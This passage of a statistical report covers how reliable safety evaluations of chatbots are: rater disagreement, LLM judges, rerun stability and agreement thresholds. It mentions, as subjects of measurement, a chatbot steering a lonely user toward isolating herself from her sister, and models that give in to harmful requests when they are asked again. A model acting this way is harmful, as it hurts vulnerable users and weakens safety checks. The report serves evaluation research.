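Rater A's 9 for the third conversation consists of the overall average of 5, plus 2 because both raters found this conversation worse than average, plus 1 because A is strict, plus 1 because A objects to this conversation in particular. Squaring each part and adding up the squares over all 12 readings gives the split:

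| Part | Sum of squares | Share | What to do if it is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 32 | 57% | Little, since raters see much the same differences |
| Rater's strictness | 12 | 21% | Calibrate the raters or adjust their scores |
| Rater and conversation together | 8 | 14% | Ask the raters for their reasons |
| Change between readings | 4 | 7% | Look for fatigue and unclear items, and collect more readings |

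Real analyses also correct for the small numbers of raters and conversations. If each rater had read each conversation only once, the last two parts could not be separated. Raters read each conversation only once in most of the safety studies in the earlier sections.

Chew and colleagues tested their approach on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people labelled whether the second sentence followed from the first and explained why. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, including their own, without knowing who had written them. The variance in these judgements was 0.94 between items, 1.16 between judges, 0.02 between the people who had written the labels, and 0.23 between pairings of writer and judge.

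Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects stable individual interpretations more than a single truth that people sometimes miss. The figures only partly support this. The largest component of the variance is how readily each judge accepted explanations, which may just be strictness. Differences between pairings of judge and explainer would be better evidence of shared interpretations, but their variance is about a quarter of that for the items. In four of the 16 pairings, people judged their own explanations, and a preference for their own would produce some of that variance. Chew and colleagues do warn that shared habits or training could produce the same pattern, and that one task with four raters can't settle the matter.

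### Do recorded characteristics explain the differences?

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) used the same kind of model to reanalyse eight datasets, including the 990 DICES conversations with American and Indian raters. Age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for 7.4% of the variance in those raters' general strictness. Cultural zone, which groups countries by how people there answered a survey of values, accounted for 7.6%. Across all eight datasets, both figures averaged about 5%.

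Demographics and culture each improved predictions in six of the eight datasets, which confirms that groups differ. But more than 90% of the variation in strictness among the DICES raters was between people in the same demographic group.

Groups with similar overall strictness can still disagree about particular conversations. Saakyan and colleagues therefore looked for "culturally sensitive" items, which a majority in exactly one cultural group would probably call unsafe. In the DICES data, 130 of the 990 conversations (13.1%) were culturally sensitive. A team that recruited only from the other group would probably have labelled these conversations safe.

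However, the test requires a probability of only 0.5, so some of these conversations will be false alarms. By a rough calculation, if both groups were evenly split on a conversation, chance alone would get it labelled "culturally sensitive" about 30% of the time. With a stricter cut-off of 0.7, the rate across the datasets falls from roughly 10% to about 3%.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, studied four datasets of offensive or hateful online comments and included the wording of each comment in their models. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no recorded rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but some mattered in combination with the text. For example, older raters reacted more strongly than younger ones to hateful words.

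In a third dataset, Maurer and colleagues split the raters at random into two demographically similar halves and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. They conclude that individual reactions to particular comments may drive much of the variation, more than rater characteristics or the comments alone. However, halving the data makes weak effects harder to detect, so some effects that did not appear in both halves may be real. The raters also judged comments, not conversations with chatbots. Still, both 2026 analyses are evidence against using a panel with one person from each group, because that person's view may differ greatly from another member's.

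### One label, or all of them?

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, divides researchers into those who resolve disagreement and those who keep it. Those who resolve it usually use adjudication or a majority vote. A third option is to choose a policy in advance and train raters to apply it.

Adjudication means that a senior rater, or the raters together, review each dispute and choose one label. It is the best way to correct slips, because the reviewer can consider the raters' reasons as well as their votes. If two raters miss the message in which Ruth hints at suicide and the third points to it, the third rater's label should be chosen. But when everyone has read the same lines and still disagrees, the final label only records the adjudicator's opinion. The team should keep the original labels so that others can tell the two cases apart.

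A majority vote is cheaper and doesn't depend on one person. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. But if they share a misunderstanding and each is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35% of the time. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) notes that the assumptions behind pooling votes often fail in practice. When raters differ in their values, the result depends on which raters are chosen. In the lynching example, the label would have been "safe" with only the White raters and "unsafe" with only the Black raters.

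Plank argues for keeping the distribution of labels (the share of raters who chose each one) and releasing every individual label, because several answers may be reasonable. A distribution also permits a finer test of classifiers. Suppose six of ten raters call a conversation manipulative. A classifier that gives "manipulative" a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.6 both match the majority. Cross-entropy, which compares a classifier's probabilities with the raters' shares, is 0.98 for the first and 0.67 for the second. Lower is better, and the second classifier scores lower because its probabilities match the raters' shares.

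This approach needs many raters. When two of three raters flag a conversation, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such raters who would flag it runs from about 9% to 99%. The distribution also includes raters' mistakes, and Plank lists separating these from meaningful variation as an unsolved problem. If 20% of raters call a reply unsafe, they may be a minority with a serious objection or people who clicked the wrong button.

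A policy can help when a safety rule needs one answer. A company has to send a reply or block it, and users with the same problem should get the same treatment. A narrow rule could settle a dispute like the one between Ruth's raters. It would also make someone responsible for the choice and let outsiders challenge it. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* describes a growing effort to break broad concepts into concrete criteria, which is how most such policies would work. As with the VERA-MH checklist, high agreement wouldn't show that the raters endorse the rule.

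A company that needs a single decision on each reply can still keep every rater's vote. It could block any reply that more than a set share of raters call unsafe. If sending a harmful reply is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one, that threshold should be 20%, provided that the share of unsafe votes measures how likely the reply is to be harmful. Where raters agree on the facts but differ in their values, the share measures the size of a minority, and the company has to decide how much weight that minority deserves. If the company asked raters separately whether a reply breaks the rule and whether they think it is harmful, it could enforce its policy and still find out which raters object to the policy.

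## Does the verdict hold when the same scenario is run again?

The earlier sections compared the labels people gave to the same conversation. Many safety tests instead generate a new conversation, called a run, each time they use a scenario. The scenario sets a user's profile, an opening and a goal. A simulated user then talks to the tested model, and an LLM judge usually labels the transcript. Two runs of the same scenario can get different verdicts even if the judge never makes a mistake, because the conversations themselves can differ.

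### What changes between runs

Suppose a team turns Ruth's conversation about her sister Ellen's visit into a scenario. In the first run, the chatbot again steers her towards putting Ellen off. In the second, it happens to ask what Ellen likes to eat, and they spend ten turns planning meals. The judge is right to mark the first conversation "isolating" and to pass the second.

The chatbot's replies differ because a language model picks each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so its replies should repeat exactly, but tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change them. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent the same prompts to small language models five times at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical replies all five times for 73.4% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B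 did so for only 17.6%.

The simulated user also varies between runs. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that search hospital records, the longest and shortest dialogues for the same task mostly differed by one to three user turns. Belli and colleagues told VERA-MH's simulated users to leave once they expected nothing more useful from the chatbot, and many seemed frustrated when they left. A chatbot may therefore have fewer turns to ask about suicidal thoughts in one run than in another.

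The model, the test software or the judge may also change between runs. A company can update a model without changing its name. Some runs also fail to produce a verdict. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, made 3,300 simulated phone calls, of which 57 produced no verdict, mostly because they never connected. It counted them as failures, which is reasonable for a test of whether an assistant completes a task. A safety test should list such runs separately, because a conversation that never took place can't be labeled safe or unsafe.

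| What the team repeats | Tested model's replies | Simulated user's replies | Model version | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling a stored transcript | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Can change |
| Generating the last reply to a stored history | Can change | Fixed | Fixed | Can change |
| Running the whole scenario | Can change | Can change | Fixed | Can change |
| Running the whole scenario after an update | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |

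Relabelling a stored transcript tests only whether the rater or judge is consistent. High agreement is not evidence that the chatbot would behave the same way if the scenario were run again.

### Judging the same transcript again

Bentley and colleagues had each of their four LLM judges label the same 90 VERA-MH transcripts five times. Alpha across the five rounds was 0.98 for GPT-4o, 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.93 for GPT-5.2 and 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they compared one round from each of the four judges, alpha was only 0.78, close to the 0.77 among the clinicians. Alpha for pairs of judges ranged from 0.73 to 0.87.

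So on these transcripts, the choice of judge mattered more than chance variation within a judge. Running GPT-5.2 five times and taking the majority verdict will remove most of its random errors, but not the consistent difference between how it and Gemini apply the rubric. Every run judged the same simulated conversations, so these figures don't show whether a chatbot that failed a suicidal user once would do so again.

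Judges can be less consistent on a broader set of labels. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots show 809 helpful or harmful behaviours in simulated conversations of up to six turns. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, labelled 240 of the transcripts three times each. All three labels matched for 82.5% of them, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.731. The judge was more consistent on harmful behaviours (kappa 0.815) than on helpful ones (0.653). Any two labels for the same transcript differed 11.7% of the time, so more than a tenth of the verdicts would change on a rerun even if every chatbot and simulated user repeated the same words.

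Judges can also agree with each other more than they agree with people. *Before You Continue* (2026) introduces TASC, a benchmark that tests whether assistants notice when the passage of time has made a request unsafe. In one scenario, a patient must stop drinking two hours before sedation and, after the cutoff, asks whether to take big gulps or steady sips of water. The label "catch" applies to replies that identify the timing conflict and change the advice. The other labels are "hedge", "ask" and "proceed".

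Two LLM judges labelled many of the replies, and a third model settled disputes. One person then labelled a sample without seeing the recorded labels. The study's highest and lowest kappas are far apart, but they describe different labels and different replies:

| Comparison | Replies | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with judge, "catch" or not | 986 from a separate set of 33 scenarios | 0.93 |
| Judge with judge, four labels | The same 986 | 0.905 |
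| Judge with judge | All 8,444 that both judges labelled | 0.858 |
| Person with recorded labels, four labels | 144 from the 33 scenarios | 0.708 |
| Person with recorded labels | A sample from the main set of 3,418 inputs | 0.53 |
| Person with recorded labels | 30 of the 144, where the user's action was safe | 0.33 |

Comparing 0.93 with 0.53 exaggerates the gap, because the first figure merges three labels into one and comes from a different set of scenarios. The fairest comparison, 0.905 with 0.708 (or with 0.735 if we exclude replies that a simple rule labelled automatically), still shows a large difference. One likely reason is that both judges received the same notes on each case, including the rule, the elapsed time and whether the user was breaking the rule. Shared notes make agreement easier, but judges who rely on them too heavily will make the same mistakes.

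The human rater could also be wrong, and with only one rater there is no way to tell. Agreement was weakest on replies to safe requests, although that kappa is based on 30 replies and its interval runs from −0.06 to 0.69. If the rater judged these replies correctly, the tested assistants' false alarm rate was higher than the published 1.95%.

TASC took only one reply per input, so none of these kappas measures whether an assistant would respond the same way again. This makes one of its comparisons harder to interpret. When the researchers stated the elapsed time in the assistant's instructions, false alarms on matched safe requests rose from 79 to 87 out of 3,900, with 55 appearing and 47 disappearing. The new instruction may have caused some of these 102 changes, but some may have happened anyway. Running the original instructions twice would have shown how many to expect by chance.

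### Two ways to fail 20% of the time

Two hypothetical chatbots, A and B, each take a test of fifty scenarios. A fails the same ten scenarios in every run and always passes the other forty. B has a one-in-five chance of failing each scenario in any run. Both have an expected unsafe rate of 20%.

Two runs of the same scenario always get the same verdict in case A. In case B, both runs fail with probability 0.2² = 0.04 and both pass with probability 0.8² = 0.64, so the verdicts match 68% of the time. This is the agreement expected by chance at a 20% failure rate, so kappa is 0. Kappa is 0 because the scenarios are all equally dangerous, not because the judge is at fault. The verdict on one run therefore adds no information about that scenario beyond the overall failure rate.

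The two chatbots need different repairs. The developer of chatbot A can study the ten bad scenarios. If ten scenarios fail in the first pass for chatbot B, about two of them will fail again in the second, along with about eight others. A developer who edits the chatbot to fix the first ten will probably see eight of them pass next time, even if the edit did nothing.

The score itself is also unsteady in case B. The standard error of a single pass is

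$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

or 5.7 percentage points, so one pass could easily give 14% and the next 26%. If a new version of the chatbot really fails 10% of the time, a single pass of each version would have to detect a difference of 10 points with a standard error of about 7. In case A, the same fifty scenarios give 20% on every pass.

A scenario in case B has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of failing at least once in ten independent runs. In case A, forty of the fifty scenarios would never fail, no matter how often the team ran them.

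Real chatbots fall between these extremes. If $p_i$ is the chance that scenario $i$ fails and $\bar{p}$ is the average, the variance in verdicts has two parts:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between scenarios}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{between runs}}$$

For a 20% failure rate, the total variance in verdicts is 0.16. All of it lies between scenarios in case A and between runs of the same scenario in case B. The expected kappa for two runs is the share of the variance that lies between scenarios.

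### How often do verdicts flip?

Larsen has the most direct measurement of whether safety verdicts hold across repeated runs. He gave 876 harmful requests to four models from three companies, using four temperatures and, at each temperature, five random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). An LLM judge labelled each of the 70,080 replies as refusing, partly complying or complying. Each model gave 20 replies to each request, and these did not all get the same label for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model.

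That range overstates the chance that a rerun changes the verdict, because it counts a request even when 19 replies matched and only one differed. It can rise but not fall as a team collects more replies to each request. It also mixes temperatures, although a deployed chatbot normally uses one. Across five seeds at a fixed temperature, the label changed for an average of 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. If most of the changed requests split four to one or three to two, two randomly chosen replies to the same request would have different labels about 4% of the time at temperature 0 and 10% at temperature 1.

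Some of the flipping comes from the labels. Merging "partly complying" with one of its two neighbouring labels lowers the average 20-reply flip rate from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on the neighbour. The judge also labelled five identical replies inconsistently for 9 of 154 requests to Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 to Llama.

The flips were heavily concentrated in a few topics. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while the 15 requests about self-harm were almost perfectly stable. The exact percentages by topic are doubtful, because the unstable requests in just three topics outnumber the total the study reports for any model. Larsen suggests that models waver where the boundary of harm is unclear. If so, results from direct requests for self-harm instructions are a poor guide to a case like Ruth's, where the difficulty is deciding what counts as harmful.

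All four models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and each request had a single reply. In a simulated conversation, both speakers vary and respond to each other's changes, so verdicts may flip more often. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) gives some support for this, although it tests how well language models play users with assigned profiles rather than safety. It ran two GPT-6 models three times on the same tasks. Kappa between runs was 0.46 and 0.47 for chat with a simulated partner, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for tasks on websites and in apps, which respond the same way every time. By the formula above, slightly more than half of the variance in chat verdicts came from differences between runs. In a safety test with a 20% unsafe rate, a kappa of 0.46 would mean that about 17% of verdicts changed from one run to the next.

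The overall scores from two runs of the same model differed by only 1.1 to 2.3 points on average, and never by more than 4.7. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can operate parts of a computer screen, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs. Yet the result changed for 17.3% of the tasks, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass. In *TRACE Bench* (2026), six role-playing models kept the same ranks through three runs of 200 dialogues. Stable totals like these justify comparing models, but individual results change too much between runs to justify publishing a list of the scenarios that a model fails.

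Test designers can make runs more alike by controlling the simulated user. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues use "anchors", which are objectives for particular turns, such as mentioning a looming deadline in turn 3. A language model checked whether each conversation had covered the scenario's objectives. Its answers for two runs of the same scenario differed in 6.1% of cases with anchors and 18.9% without them. These percentages measure changes in what the simulated user brought up, not changes in the safety verdict.

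Anchors ensure that every chatbot faces the difficult moment, but they also remove some of the variety of real users. If an anchor makes Ruth complain about Ellen in turn 4, the team can test how the chatbot responds to the complaint, but can't learn how often the chatbot would have led her to complain without the anchor.

A team should also check whether the simulated user stays in character. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) tested this in two ways. It compared 50 independent runs of the same invented patient, and it had other models fill in questionnaires about the patient after exchanges 3, 6 and 9 of a single conversation. If a similar check showed that Ruth was much lonelier in the runs that failed, the chatbot may have behaved consistently towards users who differed from run to run.

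### More scenarios or more runs?

A pilot with two runs per scenario is enough for a first estimate of how much the verdicts vary between scenarios and how much between runs. Suppose the unsafe rate over fifty scenarios is 20% and eight verdicts change between the runs. The variance between runs is half the share that changed, or 0.16 / 2 = 0.08. The total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which leaves 0.08 between scenarios and gives a kappa of 0.5. With so few scenarios this estimate is rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the share that changed is about 8% to 29%.

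The team can split the run variance by having the judge label each transcript twice. If 8% of verdicts change when the transcript stays the same, the judge accounts for 0.04 of the variance and real differences between the conversations for the other 0.04. Averaging over more runs would reduce both. If the judge were the main cause, though, only a better judge or a clearer rubric would make a single verdict more reliable.

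With $S$ scenarios and $R$ runs of each, the standard error of the unsafe rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{S R}}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between scenarios and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs. The formula treats the scenarios as a sample of the situations the team cares about. The table gives the result in percentage points for a 20% unsafe rate.

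| Design | Case A | Halfway between | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scenarios, one run each | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 50 scenarios, four runs each | 5.7 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 200 scenarios, one run each | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

With the total fixed at 200 conversations, running new scenarios is always at least as good as repeating old ones. In case A, repeats don't improve the score, because running the same ten bad scenarios again adds no information about situations the team never covered.

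If the team cares only about its fixed list of fifty scenarios, the first term under the square root disappears, and only more runs can improve precision. Some published benchmarks report error bars in this narrower sense. *VAmoS Bench* states that its error bars reflect repeat runs on 100 fixed scenarios and leave out uncertainty from the choice of scenarios, the grader and changes in deployment.

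Scenarios also cost more than runs, since someone has to write and check them. If a new scenario costs $C$ and a run costs $c$, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from about

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c} \cdot \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

runs per scenario. If writing a scenario costs as much as 16 runs and the variance is evenly split, the answer is four. Belli and colleagues recommend 100 user profiles with two conversations each for VERA-MH, based on a study of stability that they describe as forthcoming. Two conversations per profile are enough to estimate how often verdicts change across the whole test. They can't show how often the chatbot fails one particular profile.

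A team needs many runs of the same scenario to tell whether a verdict holds. A chatbot that fails 26% of the time would still get through ten runs without a failure about one time in twenty. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 runs without a failure. It makes sense to do the most runs on scenarios where a single failure would be serious, such as a user who asks about suicide methods, and to run the others only a few times.

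Scenarios aren't always independent, either. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues wrote three scenarios for each behaviour, each in a teenage and an adult version. For confidence intervals, they resampled whole behaviours, keeping all the data for each behaviour together. This is the same precaution as resampling whole conversations instead of turns.

When a team compares chatbot versions over time, an updated judge or simulated user can shift the scores, just as a drifting rater can. If the old version is still available, the team should run it again alongside the new one.

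### Mean, worst case or any failure?

After several runs, a team has to combine the verdicts. The usual summaries give very different pictures of the two chatbots.

| Summary | Case A | Case B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean unsafe rate | 20% | 20% | How often does a conversation go wrong? |
| Scenarios that fail at least once in ten runs | 20% | 89% | In how many situations can it go wrong? |
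| True failure rate of the worst scenario | 100% | 20% | How bad is the most dangerous situation? |
| Scenarios that fail in most of three runs | 20% | 10% | In how many situations is failure the usual result? |

Taking a majority vote across runs, as in the last row, is misleading. Voting makes sense when several judges label one transcript, because the aim is to remove labelling errors, but when the verdicts come from different runs, the minority verdicts describe things the chatbot really did. Chatbot B's users get a bad conversation one time in five, yet voting cuts its apparent unsafe rate to about 10% with three runs per scenario and about 6% with five.

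In his advice on sample sizes, Larsen treats the most common label across all runs as the truth and asks how many runs a team needs to recover it. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single reply matched the majority of five for 90.3% of requests, and the majority of three replies did so for 94.8%. But a request that the model refuses 12 times and answers 8 times counts as a refusal on this measure, even though someone who wants the forbidden answer can just ask again. Larsen estimates that a compliant reply would typically take only two attempts among the 454 combinations of request and model that produced any.

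The chance of at least one failure is therefore a better summary when one bad conversation would be grave or when users can keep trying. It means little without the number of runs, since chatbot B's figure is 20% with one run and 89% with ten. False alarms also add up over runs, as they do over the turns of a long conversation. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe transcripts will flag 18% of scenarios at least once in ten runs even when all ten transcripts are safe, so a person should read the flagged transcripts before the team publishes the figure.

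A scenario can look like the worst one by chance. Every scenario in case B has a true failure rate of 20%, but if the team runs each of the fifty scenarios ten times, there is about an 81% chance that at least one will fail five or more times. A team that picks out the worst scenario should run it again and report only the new runs.

For most purposes, the mean is the right headline figure, reported with the share of verdicts that changed between runs. If the team also publishes the number of failures for each scenario, readers can calculate the other summaries.

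## What does a threshold such as 0.67 or 0.80 mean?

Researchers usually interpret an agreement coefficient by comparing it with a fixed cut-off, such as 0.667 or 0.80 for Krippendorff's alpha, or by looking up a grade such as "moderate" or "good". These cut-offs began as rules of thumb for particular fields. Nobody derived them from the number of wrong labels a safety test can tolerate, and that number depends on facts the coefficient does not measure, such as whether raters make the same mistakes.

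### Where the lines came from

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, introduced the best-known grades for kappa. They called values below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They wanted consistent names for discussing one example and described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary".

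In Landis and Koch's example, two neurologists sorted patients from Winnipeg and New Orleans into four classes by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, which gives a kappa of 0.208. The band for "slight" agreement ends at 0.20 and the band for "fair" starts at 0.21, so whether this agreement counts as slight or fair depends on rounding. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.3, which covers much of both bands.

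Krippendorff had a practical reason for 0.80. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), trace the figure to a comment he made in 1980 about content analysts, who often test whether two labelled variables are related. He noted that such correlations "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. Random errors in the labels weaken a correlation. If the true correlation is $r$ and the two variables have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, it will appear as about

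$$r\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

A true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.24 if both reliabilities are 0.80, to 0.20 if they are 0.667, and to 0.15 if they are 0.50. In a sample of 100 articles, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the first of these is above the threshold, the second is roughly at it, and the third is below it. With 1,000 articles, all three would be significant. The cut-off that this argument supports therefore depends on the size of the study and the strength of the correlation it is looking for.

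Between 0.667 and 0.80, Krippendorff allows only tentative conclusions. Reidsma and Carletta give no separate reason for the lower figure. They stress his warning that the argument holds only if the disagreement is random, because errors that follow a pattern can create a spurious correlation. He advised analysts to look for such patterns and work out how they might affect the results. Carletta's 1996 article had assumed that the rule of thumb would also work for kappa.

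Two sets of grades are common for the ICC. Under Domenic Cicchetti's 1994 "rules of thumb" for evaluating psychological tests, an ICC is "poor" below 0.40, "fair" from 0.40, "good" from 0.60 and "excellent" from 0.75. Koo and Li's guideline is stricter, with "poor" below 0.50, "moderate" up to 0.75, "good" up to 0.90 and "excellent" above that. They advise researchers to grade the confidence interval instead of the estimate alone.

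| Scale | Coefficient | Lines | Grade for a value of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | Substantial |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | 0.667, 0.800 | Tentative conclusions only |
| Cicchetti | ICC | 0.40, 0.60, 0.75 | Excellent |
| Koo and Li | ICC | 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 | Good |

"Fair" means a coefficient of 0.21–0.40 for Landis and Koch but 0.40–0.59 for Cicchetti. OpenAI described its clinicians' 71–77% raw agreement as fair reliability but published no coefficient, so readers can't tell which range applies, if either does.

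### Which line did the clinician studies choose?

The two clinician studies of chatbots and mental health used different cut-offs. For VERA-MH, Bentley and colleagues treated an overall alpha of at least 0.70 as reliable, citing Krippendorff's textbook and a review of practice in mass communication research. Jafari and colleagues required 0.40 for the ICC, following Cicchetti, and 0.67 for alpha, following Krippendorff.

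The choice of threshold matters for VERA-MH, where the clinicians' alpha of 0.77 passes at 0.667 and 0.70 but fails at 0.80. Bentley and colleagues conclude that the clinicians established a reliable consensus, but on Krippendorff's scale the same value supports only tentative conclusions. The choice makes no difference for the psychiatrists in the other study, whose agreement on all eight factors is below all of these thresholds.

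Using different cut-offs for the ICC and alpha can also lead to contradictory judgments of the same ratings. When raters are about equally strict, a single-rater ICC for absolute agreement and an alpha based on squared differences are often close. If both were 0.50, the ICC would be "fair" under Jafari and colleagues' rules, but the alpha would be too low for drawing conclusions.

### From a coefficient to an error rate

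A safety team usually wants to know how often a label is wrong. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that kappa is hard to interpret in terms of the precision of a single observation. Under some strong assumptions, though, converting kappa to an error rate is simple.

Suppose each conversation is truly either safe or unsafe, half are unsafe, and two raters are each right with probability $a$. They make both kinds of mistake equally often, and one rater's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. Their labels match if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Chance agreement is 0.5, so

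$$\kappa = \frac{a^2 + (1-a)^2 - 0.5}{0.5} = (2a-1)^2, \qquad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}$$

| Kappa | Accuracy of one rater | Wrong labels per 1,000 | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 82% | 184 | 91% |
| 0.60 | 89% | 113 | 96% |
| 0.667 | 91% | 92 | 98% |
| 0.70 | 92% | 82 | 98% |
| 0.80 | 95% | 53 | 99% |

Under these assumptions, the cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.80 correspond to error rates of about 9% and 5%. Accuracy does not improve suddenly at either cut-off. The majority verdict of three raters at 0.667 is more accurate than a single rater's label at 0.80.

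The conversion is less informative if one rater is more accurate than the other, and kappa alone can't show which one that is. With accuracies $a$ and $b$, kappa is $(2a-1)(2b-1)$, so a kappa of 0.667 could come from two raters who are each right 91% of the time, or from one who is right 99% of the time and another who is right 84%.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem because they raise kappa. Suppose two raters have a kappa of 0.80 and are each right 95% of the time. The team then replaces 10% of the conversations with role-play that every rater misreads in the same way, wrongly flagging half and wrongly clearing the other half. On the remaining 90%, the raters are as accurate as before. Their agreement rises from 90% to 91% and kappa rises to 0.82, but each rater's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A majority of three is right 89% of the time, and adding more raters who share the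 misunderstanding cannot raise that above 90%.

The table therefore gives accuracy only when raters' mistakes are independent. A team can test this by having someone with better information check a random sample of conversations, including those on which the raters agreed. If the team checks only the disputed ones, it will miss any mistake that all the raters made.

### The same raters when only 2% of conversations are unsafe

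Many teams measure agreement on a test set with plenty of unsafe conversations and then use the same raters, or a classifier trained on their labels, on ordinary traffic. The raters who are right 91% of the time had a kappa of 0.667 when half the conversations were unsafe. If only 20 of every 1,000 conversations in ordinary traffic are unsafe, one of these raters correctly flags about 18 of them and wrongly flags about 90 of the 980 safe ones. She reports an unsafe rate of about 11%, more than five times the true rate.

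| | Raters right 91% of the time | Raters right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa when half are unsafe | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Kappa when 2% are unsafe | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Unsafe rate that one rater reports, true rate 2% | 10.8% | 7.1% |
| Share of that rater's flags that are correct | 17% | 27% |
| Unsafe rate from a majority of three, true rate 2% | 4.3% | 2.8% |

Kappa has fallen from 0.67 to 0.14, which Landis and Koch would call "slight", even though the raters are as accurate as before. To reach 0.80 on this traffic, they would have to be right about 99.5% of the time, whereas 95% accuracy is enough to reach the same threshold on the other set of conversations.

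A kappa above the threshold on a balanced test set is no evidence that a reported rate of unsafe conversations is accurate. In ordinary traffic, a kappa below the threshold is a useful warning that most of the raters' flags may be wrong, though it doesn't show that the raters are careless.

A team that knows its raters' error rates can correct the reported rate. If raters catch a share $s$ of unsafe conversations and wrongly flag a share $f$ of safe ones, then

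$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{s - f}$$

The corrected rate here is (0.108 − 0.092) / (0.908 − 0.092), or about 2%. When unsafe conversations are rare, a small change in the assumed rater error rate changes this estimate a lot. Assuming raters are wrong 8% of the time gives a true rate of 3.3%, while assuming 10% gives 1.0%. Kappa can't give the error rate that precisely, so the team needs a sample of conversations whose labels have been checked.

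Comparisons between chatbots are somewhat more reliable. If one chatbot is unsafe in 2% of conversations and another in 4%, a single rater from this example would report 10.8% and 12.4%. The order is right if the rater makes mistakes equally often on both chatbots, but the second chatbot's risk looks only slightly higher when it is actually double.

### How averaging raises the coefficient

Averaging several raters' scores is the simplest way to get a higher ICC. The formula for averaged scores in the section on statistics is known as the Spearman-Brown formula. Rearranged, it gives the number of raters, $k$, needed to raise a single-rater ICC of $\rho$ to a target $R$:

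$$k = \frac{R\,(1-\rho)}{\rho\,(1-R)}$$

Across all eight factors, the three psychiatrists had a single-rater ICC of 0.269. The formula in its original form gives 0.525 for the average of three raters, which matches the value Jafari and colleagues report.

| Psychiatrists averaged | ICC of the average | Cicchetti's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.42 | Fair |
| 5 | 0.65 | Good |
| 9 | 0.77 | Excellent |
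| 11 | 0.80 | Excellent |

Averaging the scores of nine psychiatrists could raise the grade from "poor" to "excellent" without any of them becoming more consistent. The gain is real only if nine psychiatrists score every reply and the team uses their average, so a team should apply its threshold to the coefficient for the kind of score it will use.

Averaging reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it can't settle the psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers, so the result can depend on whom the developer hires. Suppose again that A's school gives a reply without a disclaimer a 4 and C's school gives it a 2, and that a chatbot needs an average of at least 3 to pass. If three members of a panel of eleven come from C's school and the rest from A's, the average is 3.45 and the chatbot passes. If eight come from C's school, the average is 2.55 and it fails.

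The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how closely a panel's average would match that of another panel drawn from the same population, so someone must first decide, without the formula's help, which population counts. Jafari and colleagues rightly call averaging a policy choice. Strict rules on disclaimers may keep some users from relying too much on a chatbot, but they may also drive away people who have little other support.

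### When the interval crosses the line

The true value may be below a threshold even when the estimate is above it. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the VERA-MH conversations, its alpha with the expert clinician was 0.76, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 0.83. For GPT-4o's judgements of conversations with Gemini 3, alpha with the clinicians' consensus was 0.71, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.81. That interval contains 0.667, 0.70 and 0.80, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the three thresholds the judge would pass with more conversations. The chance that the true alpha exceeds 0.70 is only a little better than even.

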